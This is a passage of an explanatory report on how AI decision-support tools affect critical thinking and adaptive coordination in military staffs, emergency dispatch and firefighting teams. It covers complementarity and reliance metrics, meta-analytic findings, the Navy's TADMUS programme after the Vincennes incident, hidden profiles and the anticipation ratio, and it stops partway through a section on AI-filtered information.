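# How AI decision support affects critical thinking and coordination in military and emergency-response teams

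## High-stakes teams, AI decision support and how its effects are measured

AI decision support is software that gives people information, analysis or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. Armed forces, emergency control rooms and fire services now use it in high-stakes teams. Members of these teams have different roles, depend on each other and often work under time pressure, and their errors can kill people. They need to question their own reading of a situation and rearrange their work when the situation changes. The software can help with both, but it can also make both less likely, because a ready answer on a screen removes some of the reasons for arguing. Finding out which happens requires measurement, and the answer depends a good deal on what researchers choose to measure.

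### Three teams

The planning staff of a military headquarters prepares decisions for a commander. An intelligence officer estimates what the enemy has and might do, an operations officer works out how friendly forces could move, and a logistics officer checks whether the fuel and ammunition would last. Together they write courses of action, which are detailed options for reaching the commander's goal. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe strong military interest in AI for the operational level of war, where commanders have to combine a lot of information quickly before making life-and-death decisions.

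An ambulance crew works with a dispatcher whom it may never meet. The dispatcher takes the call, judges its urgency, sends a vehicle and passes on what the caller reported. The dispatcher also knows which other ambulances are free, and the crew may find on arrival that the patient is in worse shape than the caller thought, but neither has the other's information until one of them shares it.

At a large fire, the team forms on the spot. *Integrated System Design* summarises Bigley and Roberts's observations of how one fire department does this. The first captain to arrive becomes the incident commander, at least temporarily, makes an initial plan, and builds an organisation by assigning roles and tasks as more crews arrive. The system is formally rigid, with ranks, specialised jobs and extensive procedures, but at the scene people switch roles and authority moves from one person to another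 as the emergency requires.

*Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, from the US National Academies, uses the usual definition of a team from earlier research, which is two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. All three groups meet this definition. Several people who each report separately to a superior and receive their own orders do not. This distinction matters because much of the evidence on AI advice comes from individuals working alone with a system, and those results don't show what happens when a colleague can object.

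### Three kinds of support

Some AI supplies information, such as a summary of incoming reports for an intelligence officer, a transcript of an emergency call, or a map showing the likely edge of a fire. Other AI proposes options, such as a course of action, a hospital for a patient, or where to send fire engines. Some AI is directed at teamwork itself, either prompting a team that has stopped sharing information or filling its own role as a team member.

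One product can do all of these, and a chatbot on a staff officer's laptop often will. It is still useful to distinguish them because their errors differ. A false report misleads everyone about the situation, while a system may suggest a poor option even when its information is accurate. Bad coaching can draw attention away from the person who has noticed something.

Experts disagree about whether software should be called a team member. According to the National Academies chapter, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers terms like "supertools" because "teammate" raises expectations that designers cannot meet and obscures who is in control. The committee behind the chapter kept the word because it considered the important question to be whether the parts depend on each other. A soldier's helmet or map improves performance, but the soldier and the equipment are not interdependent in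 this sense. The committee also denied that calling an AI a teammate gives it equal authority.

Human-AI teams differ enough that findings about one type transfer poorly to another. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 54 experiments from 53 papers by how the team was organised. In the largest group, with 18 experiments, one AI advised one person, who then made the decision. In the next largest, with 11, three or more members in different roles worked closely together, such as a human pilot and a human photographer flying a reconnaissance mission with an AI navigator. The two types differ in leadership, communication and dependence on others, and the high-stakes teams described above resemble the reconnaissance crew far more than they resemble one person advised by an AI.

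### Behaviour that an observer can record

Team critical thinking is a team's habit of questioning its assessment by looking for gaps, conflicting evidence, untested assumptions and alternatives. Most of this happens aloud, so an observer with a recording can mark each moment when a member challenges an assumption ("We are treating the bridge as intact. Who has checked?"), brings up a fact that conflicts with the current view, points out something the team does not know, or suggests a different explanation. The observer can also mark how the team responds, since a challenge that everybody ignores does little to improve the assessment.

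Adaptive coordination means changing who does what, who tells whom what, and when, as the situation or workload changes. *Linking physiological coordination and behavioral pattern complexity to team adaptation and performance*, a paper on teams in medical simulations, classifies coordination by whether it involves actions or information, and by whether it is explicit (stated) or implicit (done without a request). After a surprise, an observer would therefore look for reassigned tasks, reordered work, changes in reporting, and help given before anyone asks. In the ambulance case, the dispatcher who hears that the patient is deteriorating and sends a second vehicle without being asked is coordinating an action implicitly.

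Burtscher and colleagues coded this kind of behaviour in real work in a 2010 study, which is included in the review *Integrating teamwork, clinician occupational well-being and patient safety*. They filmed 40 cases in a Swiss teaching hospital in which 19 anaesthetists and 14 nurses put patients under anaesthesia, and scored performance with a checklist. Compared with the low-performing teams, the high-performing ones increased their task management (directing and distributing the work) when something out of the ordinary occurred. Information management did not change. This design is useful because it ties the behaviour to an event. Simply counting reassignments or objections would give high scores to teams that swap jobs for no reason or quarrel often.

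Interviews can add information that video recordings miss. In *Adaptive coordination in surgical teams*, Bogdanovic, Perry and colleagues (2015) interviewed 33 surgeons, other physicians and nurses and identified four forms of coordination: task management, information management, teaching and leadership. People's accounts of how they adapt can't replace a record of what they did, but they help an observer decide what to look for. The next section covers the established measures of team communication, as well as shared mental models, the overlapping understanding that lets members anticipate each other.

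Three quantities that appear often in evaluations of AI tools measure none of this. The first is speed. A staff that finishes its plan in half the time may have worked more efficiently, or it may have dropped the hour in which someone used to criticize the plan. Speed can be a fair outcome in its own right, and when a patient has stopped breathing it is nearly the only one that matters. In another study by Burtscher and colleagues, from 2011, 15 doctor-nurse pairs worked through a simulated anaesthesia, and the pairs that did more information management also reached decisions sooner. Speed went along with good teamwork in that study, but decision times alone could not have shown this.

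Counting the options a team considers is no better as a measure of critical thinking. Software can generate ten courses of action that all depend on the same unexamined assumption about the enemy's reserves, and a team could read all ten without considering an alternative to it.

User satisfaction is perhaps the most misleading of these measures, because people may give high ratings to a system that agrees with them. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice by behaviour (*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 2026). Many of the experiments also asked participants about trust, confidence or usefulness. The reviewers concluded that these impressions do not necessarily show whether people follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

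### Gain, complementarity and reliance

Outcome measures begin with a performance score, P. In the simplest case P is the share of decisions that turn out right. Two comparisons follow from it:

Gain over the team = P(team with AI) − P(team alone)

Complementarity = P(team with AI) − max[P(team alone), P(AI alone)]

"Max" means the larger of the two values in the brackets. Complementarity is present when the result is above zero, meaning that people with AI do better than both the people alone and the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2020 experiment discussed below, used the same test. Much of the literature calls a positive result "synergy" and a gain over people alone "augmentation".

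Suppose a team faces 100 decisions. The team alone gets 75 right, and the AI alone gets 90 right. With the AI's advice, the team is right in 95% of the 90 cases where the advice is right and in 30% of the 10 where it is wrong, which gives 85.5 + 3 = 88.5 correct decisions. This is 13.5 more than the team gets right alone but 1.5 fewer than the AI gets right alone, so complementarity is −1.5.

A fire chief can use the gain to decide whether crews should have the tool, given that crews will make the decisions either way. It is the right comparison wherever law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, which covers most uses of force and much of emergency medicine. Complementarity shows whether the people and the software are correcting each other's errors. A negative value means that, on the quantity measured, some of the machine's correct answers are not reaching the final decision. It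 does not require removing the team, whose members carry responsibility and do much that the score leaves out.

To find where, one needs to know what people thought before they saw the advice. Over-reliance is following AI advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement or the available evidence would have been right. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. As rates:

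Over-reliance rate = among cases where the advice is wrong and the person was right at first, the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer

Under-reliance rate = among cases where the advice is right and the person was wrong at first, the share in which the person keeps their own answer

These definitions follow Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), who had participants in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* answer, see the advice, and answer again. They report the reverse shares, meaning how often people rightly keep their own answer and how often they rightly change it. With two possible answers, each rate above is one minus the matching share.

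The worked example can extend this point if we also assume that each decision has two possible answers, that the team's 75% accuracy is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, and that nobody abandons a correct answer that the AI has confirmed.

| | Cases | Team right before advice | Team right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice right | 90 | 67.5 | 85.5 |
| AI advice wrong | 10 | 7.5 | 3 |
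| All | 100 | 75 | 88.5 |

When the AI's advice was right, the team started with the wrong answer in 22.5 cases and kept it in 4.5, an under-reliance rate of 20%. When the advice was wrong, the team started with the right answer in 7.5 cases and abandoned it in 4.5, an over-reliance rate of 60%. If over-reliance fell to 40%, the team would match the AI's score of 90, and any further reduction would produce complementarity.

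Not all studies count this way, and the choice of method can change the results greatly. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis examined, ten used a simpler tally, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Ten others used the method of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies every combination of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. Under the simpler tally, the same behaviour in the example above gives 70% over-reliance (7 of 10) and 5% under-reliance (4.5 of 90). Percentages from different papers may therefore not be comparable. The agreement fraction, used in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is cruder still. It is the share of all decisions that match the system's, so by itself it cannot distinguish good judgement from obedience.

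The outcome formulas do not measure thinking either. In the example, a team that copied the AI every time would score 90 and beat the team that sometimes disagreed with it. Copying becomes a problem when the AI gets less accurate, and CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. The next table varies only the AI's accuracy. The team is still right in 95% of cases after right advice and 30% after wrong advice, and its unaided score is still 75.

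| AI alone | Team with AI | Gain over the team | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 88.5 | +13.5 | −1.5 |
| 80 | 82 | +7 | +2 |
| 60 | 69 | −6 | −6 |

The same people, behaving in the same way, achieve complementarity with an AI that is 80% accurate but would do better without one that is 60% accurate. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 69%. A single favourable trial is therefore weak evidence of how a tool will perform in unfamiliar fires or against a deceptive enemy. Evaluators need both the outcome scores and a record of the team's behaviour.

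Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity can only be calculated once the true answers are known, so it cannot help a commander decide in the moment whether to believe the AI. It is also purely relative, so a bad team and a bad AI can show complementarity by being slightly less bad together than either is alone. The formula ignores time and effort, so a small improvement that took an hour of extra checking counts the same as one that took none. A more basic problem for planning staffs is that there is often no answer key. No system can remove the uncertainty about what the enemy will do, and nobody learns how the rejected course of action would have gone. Researchers then have to use expert ratings or simulated outcomes as their P.

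### What the experiments found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) has been the main reference on these comparisons for several years. This meta-analysis statistically pools 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). The typical experiment therefore resembled the worked example, with a clear gain over people alone but no complementarity.

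The average covers two opposite results: the combination outperformed both people and the AI when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues ran under one design. In one, spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In another, classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. The suggested explanation is that people who know a subject also know when to distrust advice about it. This hypothesis is plausible but unconfirmed; if it is right, trained crews would benefit more from AI support than the volunteers in most experiments.

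Results also varied by type of task. Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options showed losses (g = −0.27). Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, suggested complementarity (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes, the result was not distinguishable from zero. In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after input from the AI, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the job to the person and the AI in advance.

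Most of that AI was older and non-generative. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the papers. They covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 effect sizes where researchers had also tested the AI alone). Division of labour was associated with better results this time, which fits the complaint that earlier experiments had hardly tried it. Vaccaro and colleagues call such associations exploratory, and warn that putting gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality on one scale does not make them equivalent for practical decisions.

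People working with AI sometimes outperform the AI alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), more than 1,500 participants worked with AI systems about as accurate as they were, and in every condition the combination outperformed both the person and the AI alone. Adding explanations helped no more than showing the AI's confidence. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o alone solved 71% of the problems, more than the average person, and people working with it did better still. A weaker model that solved 39% alone also raised people's performance, by an average of 16 percentage points compared with 24 for GPT-4o.

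The design of the experiments may also be partly to blame. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study ran for one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants had been right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. Their results tended to be better, most visibly where the AI also gave explanations: g = 0.30 with explanations and feedback, −0.31 with explanations alone. The evidence is tentative, since no study deliberately varied feedback and the positive estimate is compatible with zero. Still, dispatchers who hear back from the hospital can learn when the software errs, whereas staff planning for a war that has not started have no outcomes to learn from.

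All of this evidence is indirect for high-stakes teams. The baseline in both meta-analyses is "humans alone", with samples that include doctors, students and online workers. The scores measure task performance, not whether people raised challenges or reassigned work. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 reliance experiments, 20 of which used novices. In 34 of the papers that Hughes and Habli examined, the "team" was one person and one AI.

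### A framework for where AI could help

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, identify three functions a group must perform to think well: reasoning, memory and attention. Reasoning covers goals, trade-offs and judgement. AI could expose assumptions, generate rival hypotheses or play devil's advocate, while people supply context and bear responsibility. Memory includes knowing which colleague knows what, and AI could track past decisions and who has which expertise. Attention covers what the team monitors and what it ignores, and AI could scan data without tiring while people handle unfamiliar cases. A fourth element, which they call meta-coordination, links these functions through roles, decision rights and rules for escalating problems.

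For a fire command post, this is a list of places to look for the effects of AI. An AI that monitors sensor feeds may improve attention without changing reasoning. If the incident commander stops scanning the building because the software does it, attention may get worse. This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search and checking.

Ferrario and colleagues call the framework high-level and programmatic rather than formal or prescriptive, and it does not predict how large any effect will be. It also fits poorly with some of the evidence it cites. Gonzalez and colleagues see the best prospects for complementarity in classification, prediction and diagnosis under uncertainty, but the 2024 meta-analysis found average losses in that kind of task, where people choose among fixed options. They acknowledge that much of the supporting evidence comes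 from laboratories, small deployments and early prototypes.

Their advice on measurement is more immediately usable. They recommend that evaluators record the quality of the team's process as well as speed, accuracy and trust: whether members pursue the same goal, how they divide the labour, whether the workload is balanced, and how often the team recovers from an error. Researchers have been slow to do this. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) classified 104 empirical studies of people working with AI. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust, and team processes ranked below explainability and decision-making.

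## What research on human teams shows about shared thinking and coordination

Long before AI advice existed, psychologists recorded how members of teams on ships, in operating theatres and in cockpits question each other and rearrange their work. Studies of AI in teams borrow many of these psychologists' measures. In their experiments, teams given extra information often perform better, but sometimes they only agree sooner on the wrong answer.

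### Three accounts of team cognition

Team cognition is the knowledge and patterns of interaction through which a team perceives, remembers and decides. Theorists disagree about whether knowledge or interaction matters more.

Much military research starts from shared mental models, which are team members' overlapping understandings of the task, the equipment and each other's roles. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe a 1993 synthesis of this work by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, and note that later researchers separate models of the task (goals, procedures, equipment) from models of the team (roles, norms, expertise). According to the National Academies chapter, members who share models can predict what their colleagues will need. Acting on such a prediction without being asked is called implicit coordination. For example, a pump operator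 who knows that the hose crew is about to climb a floor can raise the pressure before anyone calls for it.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner observed that people who work or live together divide up what they need to remember. In a transactive memory system, each member knows some things well and knows roughly who knows the rest. A fire commander does not have to remember how gas runs through a factory if she knows which officer does. This saves effort, but it depends on members being right about who knows what and being able to reach those people.

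Nancy Cooke and colleagues argue that team cognition is an activity that members carry out together by asking, telling, correcting and responding in a particular setting. If this theory, called interactive team cognition, is right, researchers cannot measure team cognition by testing each member's knowledge and averaging the scores. They have to record the members' exchanges.

The three accounts lead to different predictions about how a new source of information will affect a team. Suppose a fire service gives its incident commander a tablet that forecasts where the edge of the fire will be in ten minutes. On the shared-model account, the tablet helps if the other officers come to expect what the commander expects. If only she can see the forecast, her expectations and theirs diverge, and her orders may surprise crews that used to anticipate them. If everyone can see the forecast and it is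 wrong, the crews may coordinate smoothly while sharing the same false expectations.

In Wegner's account, a team relies on a directory of who knows what, so the crews have to learn what the forecast includes, such as wind and terrain, and what it leaves out, such as the propane tank a neighbour mentioned. The likely failure is that the officer who used to watch the smoke stops watching it because the tablet now seems to cover it.

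In Cooke's account, the tablet's effect on radio traffic matters most. Before the tablet, the commander may have called her officers every few minutes to ask what they could see. If the tablet makes those calls seem unnecessary, the team has lost part of its thinking, even if each member is better informed.

These accounts are compatible, and a team probably relies on all three mechanisms. But an evaluator would examine different evidence for each: members' separate descriptions of the situation, their answers about who knows what, or recordings of their radio traffic.

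### Shared knowledge, communication and performance

The correlation between team cognition and performance is well established. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, pooled 231 correlations from 65 independent studies and found strong positive relationships. These correlations do not establish the direction of cause. Shared knowledge may improve performance, but teams that practise together and succeed also have more chance to build it. Results also depend on how team cognition is measured. In a simulated emergency-response task with human, mixed and all-AI teams, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What Is My Teammate*, found that members' perceptions of their team's cognition did not predict performance.

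Marlow (2018) cites earlier meta-analyses that linked better team performance both to sharing facts that only certain members hold and to sharing information openly in general. The quality of a team's communication is a better guide to performance than the quantity, according to *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, an Association for Psychological Science article summarising work by Marlow and colleagues. Better communication went with better performance in face-to-face teams and in teams whose members knew each other, but the researchers did not find this effect in virtual or unfamiliar teams. An ambulance crew and a dispatcher who have never met form a team that is both virtual and unfamiliar.

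Experiments with simulated drone crews compare the accounts more directly. In *Training adaptive teams*, 26 teams flew nine missions, three of which tested how they coped with novel situations. Some teams were cross-trained, learning each other's jobs to build shared knowledge, and others took a conventional course in procedures. A third group had perturbation training, in which trainers constrained the team's usual interactions during practice so that members had to find new ways to coordinate. The perturbation-trained teams adapted best. Practice at interacting differently therefore did more to help teams adapt than training meant to build shared knowledge did, as Cooke's account would suggest.

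*Team coordination dynamics* reports a less intuitive result. Members came back for a second session either to the same team or to a newly mixed one, and the researchers introduced "roadblocks", unexpected changes in the task. The mixed teams adapted better. This is awkward for any account in which familiarity builds the shared knowledge that makes teams flexible. One possible reading is that long-standing teams settle into a routine and hold on to it. The finding depends on the method, however, since a mathematical analysis of how coordination varied over time revealed the difference and a traditional analysis did not. It is slim support for a policy of reshuffling crews. (A later section takes up versions of the drone task in which software fills one of the seats.)

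### Facts that only one member holds

In a hidden profile, a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the problem in 1985 by asking groups of students to choose among candidates for student president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information. But when the researchers divided the information about that candidate's strengths among the members, most groups chose someone else, even though together they still had all the information they needed.

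For example, four members of an emergency staff might have to choose between two evacuation routes, where every advantage counts equally. Route A has four advantages, each known to only one member: the bridge has just reopened, a second lane is clear, the police can control the junctions, and there is fuel along the way. Route B has three advantages, which all four members know.

| | Advantages of A | Advantages of B | Preferred route |
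|---|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | 1 | 3 | B |
| All four members, pooled | 4 | 3 | A |

Everyone enters the meeting favouring B. Because they agree, nothing prompts them to look for more facts, and each member's reason for liking A seems minor next to three solid reasons for B.

Chance also works against the facts that only one person holds. Stasser and Titus expressed this in a simple model. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability p, and n people know it, the group hears it with probability

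1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, each advantage of B, which all four members know, comes up with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Each advantage of A, which only one member knows, comes up with probability 40%. The whole group can see that A is ahead only if all four of its advantages come up, and the probability of that is 0.4⁴, or less than 3%. Even if members mention 80% of what they know, it is only 41%. These calculations treat remarks as independent, but they are not, because people who already favour B have little reason to mention a point for A.

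The effect has held up well. In Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had full information.

High-stakes teams have an advantage over students with a written case because their roles indicate who is likely to know what. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found in 1995 that groups discussed more of the unshared facts when everybody knew who held which expertise, as transactive memory theory would suggest. Even with clear roles, the logistics officer may be the only person who has heard about the bridge and may not realise that the others have not. Software that can read every member's reports could in principle bring such facts together, and the next section covers experiments that have tried this with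 AI.

### The Vincennes and the Navy's decision-support display

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, describes a central error. The officer responsible for air defence passed on unconfirmed reports from subordinates, telling the captain that the aircraft had turned to attack and was descending and speeding up. He could have seen on the console in front of him that it was climbing. Sperry thinks the stress of the ship's recent skirmishes with Iranian gunboats probably affected the officer's judgement.

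The correct altitude was available in the room, but the team acted on an understanding of the situation that contradicted it. A congressional investigation suggested that stress may have contributed, and the Navy responded with a research programme on training and displays called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, first examined how officers make decisions, concentrating on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight from the ship's combat information centre. Officers matched events to something they had seen before in 87% of the exchanges about what was going on, and built a new explanation in 12%. In baseline simulator tests, experienced officers also made errors like those on the Vincennes. They mixed up the numbers that identify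 radar contacts, recalled climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

The display that came out of this work plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time, so that officers did not have to remember them, and ranked contacts by priority. It was not AI in the current sense. Its designers decided not to filter or heavily process the data and to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. One panel, the "basis for assessment", listed the evidence for and against the current judgement of a contact, what was unknown, and which assumptions the judgement required. For instance, calling an aircraft a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, and seeing that assumption written down might prompt an officer to send a friendly aircraft to look.

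Eight expert Navy teams tested an early version of the display. Each team ran two simulated peacekeeping scenarios with it and two without it, with the order balanced across teams. The scenarios included many ambiguous contacts. At set times, the researchers asked the teams which contacts mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the display, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the display were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not issue more warnings or aim fire-control radar at more aircraft, both of which would have been provocative.

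The display also changed what people talked about. Teams exchanged less raw sensor data and needed fewer clarifications about details such as speed and altitude. Morrison and colleagues tested whether teams instead talked more about the aircraft's likely behaviour, intent or future actions, and found no difference. The officers looked most often at the panels for quick recognition and less at the basis for assessment, though they rated it a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time.

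The trial had only eight teams, so it could easily have missed a modest change in discussion, and the researchers could not test the panels separately. It is good evidence that a well-designed display can improve real command teams' situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. There was no sign that the display made teams question their assessments more.

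### Training teams to adapt their coordination

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty worked on the training side of TADMUS at the research company Alphatech. They expected good teams to coordinate explicitly, by asking and answering, when the workload was low, and to shift to implicit coordination as it rose, because an overloaded team does not have time for requests. Their 1999 paper, *Adaptive Team Coordination*, reports an experiment on whether teams can learn this shift. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) gives the sample as sixty military officers in teams of five. Much of the detail about the experiment comes from *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994), a thesis by a naval officer who took part in it.

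Each team filled five posts in a simulated combat information centre and went through an easy and a hard scenario both before and after training. The number and ambiguity of contacts set the level of stress. A control group received no relevant training. A second group learned to recognise signs of stress in each other and to respond by helping overloaded colleagues and passing on information without being asked. They watched videos of good and bad teamwork and practised on the simulator. A third group had the same training, but the experimenters also prompted the tactical action officer every three minutes to tell the team briefly how he saw the situation. Two trained observers scored each run on scales from 1 to 7.

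| Training | Performance before | Performance after | Teamwork before | Teamwork after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.40 | 3.53 |
| Coordination training | 3.56 | 4.28 | 3.54 | 4.26 |
| Coordination training and leader's reports | 4.69 | 5.52 | 4.56 | 5.42 |

The trained groups improved by 0.72 and 0.83 points on performance, while the control group hardly changed. In Green's tests, training had a statistically significant effect on both performance (p = 0.011) and teamwork (p = 0.008). The evidence is weaker than it looks because there were only four teams in each condition, and the analysis counted each team's easy and hard runs as if they came from separate teams. The two sites also had different observers, who used the scale differently, which Green found peculiar and could not explain.

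The leader's reports may have added very little. Teams that received them improved by 0.11 points more than the other trained group, and Green did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. These teams finished far ahead, but they were already more than a point ahead before training.

Accounts of the same experiment also differ on stress, which was the reason for the programme. Serfaty writes that the training helped especially under high stress and produced a dramatic shift towards anticipating others' needs. In Green's analysis, stress had no significant effect, and teams with the coordination training alone gained more in the easy scenario than in the hard one. Sperry, who used the data to compare the best teams with the weaker ones, found that high stress lowered teamwork and communication. The safest conclusion is that a short course improved how observers rated these teams.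 This is consistent with Delise (2010), which pooled 21 studies and found that team training was associated with greater team effectiveness, including better teamwork skills.

Green also saw a danger in the leader's reports. They give everyone the same picture, but a subordinate who has noticed something different may take the report as settled and keep quiet. He recommended telling teams explicitly to speak up when they disagree. An earlier Alphatech experiment supports his concern. According to Sperry, sharing the leader's current assessment reduced explicit coordination and raised the error rate. A software summary that appears on every screen every few minutes would serve much the same purpose as the leader's report, and a team might find it harder to dispute.

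### The anticipation ratio

Researchers measure the shift to implicit coordination with the anticipation ratio, which compares the information that members send with the information they request:

Anticipation ratio = information transfers ÷ information requests

A crew that makes 30 information transfers and 10 requests has a ratio of 30/10 = 3. If each request gets one answer, 10 of the transfers are answers and the other 20 were unprompted. A crew that makes 12 transfers and 24 requests has a ratio of 12/24 = 0.5, and at least half of its requests go unanswered.

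Later work broadly supports the idea behind the measure. Butchibabu (2016) cites studies in which teams under time pressure worked faster when they relied mainly on implicit coordination, and teams under heavy workload made fewer errors when they used more of it. Nonose and colleagues (2015) and Gontar and colleagues (2017) also linked the ratio to team performance.

But the definition of the ratio varies. Butchibabu describes it as total communications divided by requests. If the total includes requests, the crews above score 40/10 = 4 and 36/24 = 1.5. The second crew then appears to anticipate well, because no team that communicates can score below one.

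The anticipation ratio also doesn't account for what members say. The air-defence officer on the Vincennes who passed on a false altitude report without being asked would have raised his team's score. A member who says "That doesn't fit, are we sure it's descending?" lowers it, because the question counts as a request. A team could therefore improve its ratio by thinking less critically.

Software that answers routine questions can also change the ratio without making anyone better or worse at anticipating a colleague. If a new display makes five questions and their five answers unnecessary in the first crew, the ratio rises from 3 to 25/5 = 5. If it removes six questions and six answers in the second crew, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 6/18 = 0.33. Anyone who uses the ratio to evaluate AI support needs to know which messages disappeared and whether any of them were challenges.

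### Heavy workload and surprise

Entin and Serfaty's theory suggests that good teams under pressure should need fewer requests and instructions. But in the anaesthesia cases that Burtscher and colleagues filmed, the better teams did more to direct and distribute work when something unusual happened.

The two lines of research may involve different kinds of pressure. A ship's team tracking twice as many contacts is doing more of a familiar job, so members who know the routine can work without talking it through. When a patient reacts unexpectedly during the induction of anaesthesia, the routine itself may no longer apply. Team members' expectations of each other are then based on a plan that has just failed, so someone has to say aloud what happens next. This explanation is untested, and it rests on one naval experiment and one small anaesthesia study that coded behaviour differently. It suggests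 that a team talking less is not a reliable general sign of good teamwork, and that an evaluation of AI support should include a real surprise as well as a heavy workload.

### Training officers to question their own story

Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and colleagues worked on how people test an assessment that already seems to make sense. They accept that experienced people mostly decide by recognition, as Morrison and colleagues also found, and their critical-thinking training teaches naval and army officers to check the resulting assessment when doing so is worthwhile.

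The officer first turns the assessment into a story that covers past, present and future: this aircraft took off to attack us, it is closing, and it will fire within a few minutes. He then looks for gaps, such as no radar signal from the aircraft, and for conflicts, such as increasing altitude. Next he tries to explain each conflict and notes what he has to assume to do so, perhaps that the altitude reading is faulty or that the pilot is planning an unusual approach. One such assumption may be reasonable. If the story needs several, the officer should try a different one, for instance that this is an airliner on a scheduled route, and see whether it needs fewer assumptions.

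Throughout the method, the officer uses a quick test to decide whether to think further. He asks whether there is time before he must act, whether a mistake would be serious, and whether the situation is unusual. If delay is too dangerous or the case is routine, he acts on his first assessment. This makes the method more practical than a general instruction to be critical, which would be useless to a crew with twenty seconds left. However, his estimate of the time available may be wrong for the same reason as the rest of his assessment. An officer who mistakenly believes that an aircraft is diving at his ship will also believe that he has no time to check.

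The Navy built critical-thinking training into larger packages. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced computer trainer for tactical decision-making that came out of the programme when smaller budgets and crews were moving more training on board ship. *Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) describes the final TADMUS experiment, which involved 96 naval officers in sixteen six-person teams. Eight teams received critical-thinking lessons adapted from the Cohen and Freeman material, training in teamwork, practice in running structured debriefings, and the decision-support display for their two senior officers. The other eight had the ordinary course and displays.

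Johnston and colleagues cite an analysis by Smith, Johnston and Paris which found that the combined package improved decision-making. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the critical-thinking lessons, because no team received them without the rest of the package. The groups may also have differed from the start, since the researchers could not assign participants at random and took no measurements before training. They scored teamwork behaviour, the timing and accuracy of the team's actions, and perceived workload, but did not separately measure how often officers pointed out a gap, a conflict or an assumption, which the lessons had taught them to do.

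## How AI-supplied information changes a team's shared picture

The designers of the Navy's TADMUS display chose not to filter the data much before officers saw it. Current AI systems, by contrast, select, summarise and interpret information before people see it, so the team's shared picture depends on what the software passes on and what people do with it.

Suppose software searches a building's records during a warehouse fire and finds a note about gas cylinders behind the north wall. Four things have to happen before the note protects anyone.

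| Step | What can improve | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The software filters and summarises | Overlooked facts surface, and searching takes less time | The summary omits the cylinders or puts them behind the wrong wall |
| Someone reads the result | The warning comes earlier | The reader is busy, or has learned to ignore warnings |
| The reader tells the others | Every crew plans around the same fact | Only one person knows, or people stop exchanging the reports that kept everyone informed |
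| The team revises its assessment | A wrong first impression gets corrected | The team keeps its first impression because nobody can confirm the new fact |

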